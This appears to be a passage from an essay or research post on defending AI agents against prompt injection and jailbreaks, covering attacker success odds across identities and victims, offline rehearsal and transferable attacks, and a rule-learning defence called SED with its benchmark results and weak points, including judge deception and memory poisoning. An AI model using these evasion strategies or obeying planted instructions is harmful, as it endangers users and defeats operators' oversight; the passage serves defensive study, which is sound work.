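Even unreliable detection therefore greatly lowers the attacker's chance of success if the block is permanent. An attacker who can return under a new identity gets another chance each time. With a 10% chance of a block after each failure, the chance of success rises from 4.8% with one identity to 62% with 20.

Permanent blocks are hard to enforce against prompt injection. Someone attempting a jailbreak needs an account with the service, which the operator can close. Someone who plants an instruction in a web page or an email may have no account. The operator can block the sender or website, but the attacker can easily switch to a new address.

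The attacker can also spread attempts across many victims. As Anthropic notes in the Fable 5.1 card, one email can go to a thousand inboxes. Each agent then faces a single attempt, so no user sees a suspicious series of failures. If each copy independently has a 0.5% chance of success, an attacker who doesn't care which user falls victim has a better than 99% chance of succeeding at least once. An operator might notice the pattern, but only by comparing messages across users.

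An attacker can do much of the trial and error out of the operator's sight. They can buy the same product and practise on their own account, or use another model, as someone attacking a private Go program can practise on KataGo. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues found that pages optimised against one agent also worked on others without further queries. Gray Swan's earlier coding attacker had learned on older Claude models and still succeeded in 13 of 40 scenarios with Opus 5. Limiting attempts against the deployed agent does not prevent this preparation.

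The objection is strongest for a private agent with unusual tools, few outside sources of text and staff who investigate alarms. Its operator can reasonably assume a low number of attempts if they have measured how often failed attacks raise an alarm and how hard it is for an attacker to try again. Operators cannot rely on users to notice attacks, since all 8,648 successful attacks in the competition hid the harmful action from the user.

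### A defence that learns from successful attacks

Most defences stay the same while the attacker learns from each attempt. Le, Gondi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Defense*, propose a system called SED that changes too, without retraining the model:

1. Before a task, SED finds up to three stored rules that best match the user's request, and adds them and the more general rules above them to the agent's instructions.
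2. The agent carries out the task.
3. A language model acting as a judge reads the full record and decides whether the agent did something harmful.
4. If it did, SED writes a general rule about what to check next time and merges it with the rules it already has.

With DeepSeek V4 Flash as the agent, SED lowered the success rate of prompt injections on AgentDojo from 49% to 0.42%. The next best defence in the comparison lowered it to 3.7%. With SED, the agent still completed 89.7% of ordinary tasks, the same rate as without a defence. SED started each benchmark with no rules, so the 0.42% includes the attacks it learned from.

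The AgentDojo attacks were static. Le and colleagues also tested attackers who revise their prompts after seeing the defended agent's answers, but only with jailbreaks. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, static attacks succeeded 3.1% of the time against SED, while two adaptive attacks succeeded 7.8% and 17.8% of the time. Without a defence, the adaptive attacks succeeded 50% and 98% of the time. SED made the adaptive attacks much less successful, but the static test understated the remaining risk. How SED would do against adaptive prompt injection is still unknown.

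SED learns only from attacks that succeed, so an attacker can learn from a hundred refusals before SED stores anything. Success within k attempts counts the first success, so SED can lower it only if it has already learned a relevant rule from another attack. Le and colleagues suggest starting with rules drawn from earlier attacks, which would help if the new attack resembles them. SED mainly helps by preventing repeats. If many users shared one set of rules, an email sent to a thousand inboxes might succeed a few times instead of hundreds.

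Another weakness is that the judge in these experiments was the same model as the agent, so an attack that misled the agent might also mislead the judge, and SED would then learn nothing from it. SED also chooses which rules to apply based on the user's request, before the agent has read any planted text, so a relevant rule may go unused if the attack appears in an unfamiliar kind of task.

The memory is also a new target for attackers. Le and colleagues cite studies in which attackers planted false experiences in the memory of self-improving agents and so compromised them in later sessions. An attacker who succeeds once no longer has to retry, because the agent reintroduces the attack each time it consults its memory.
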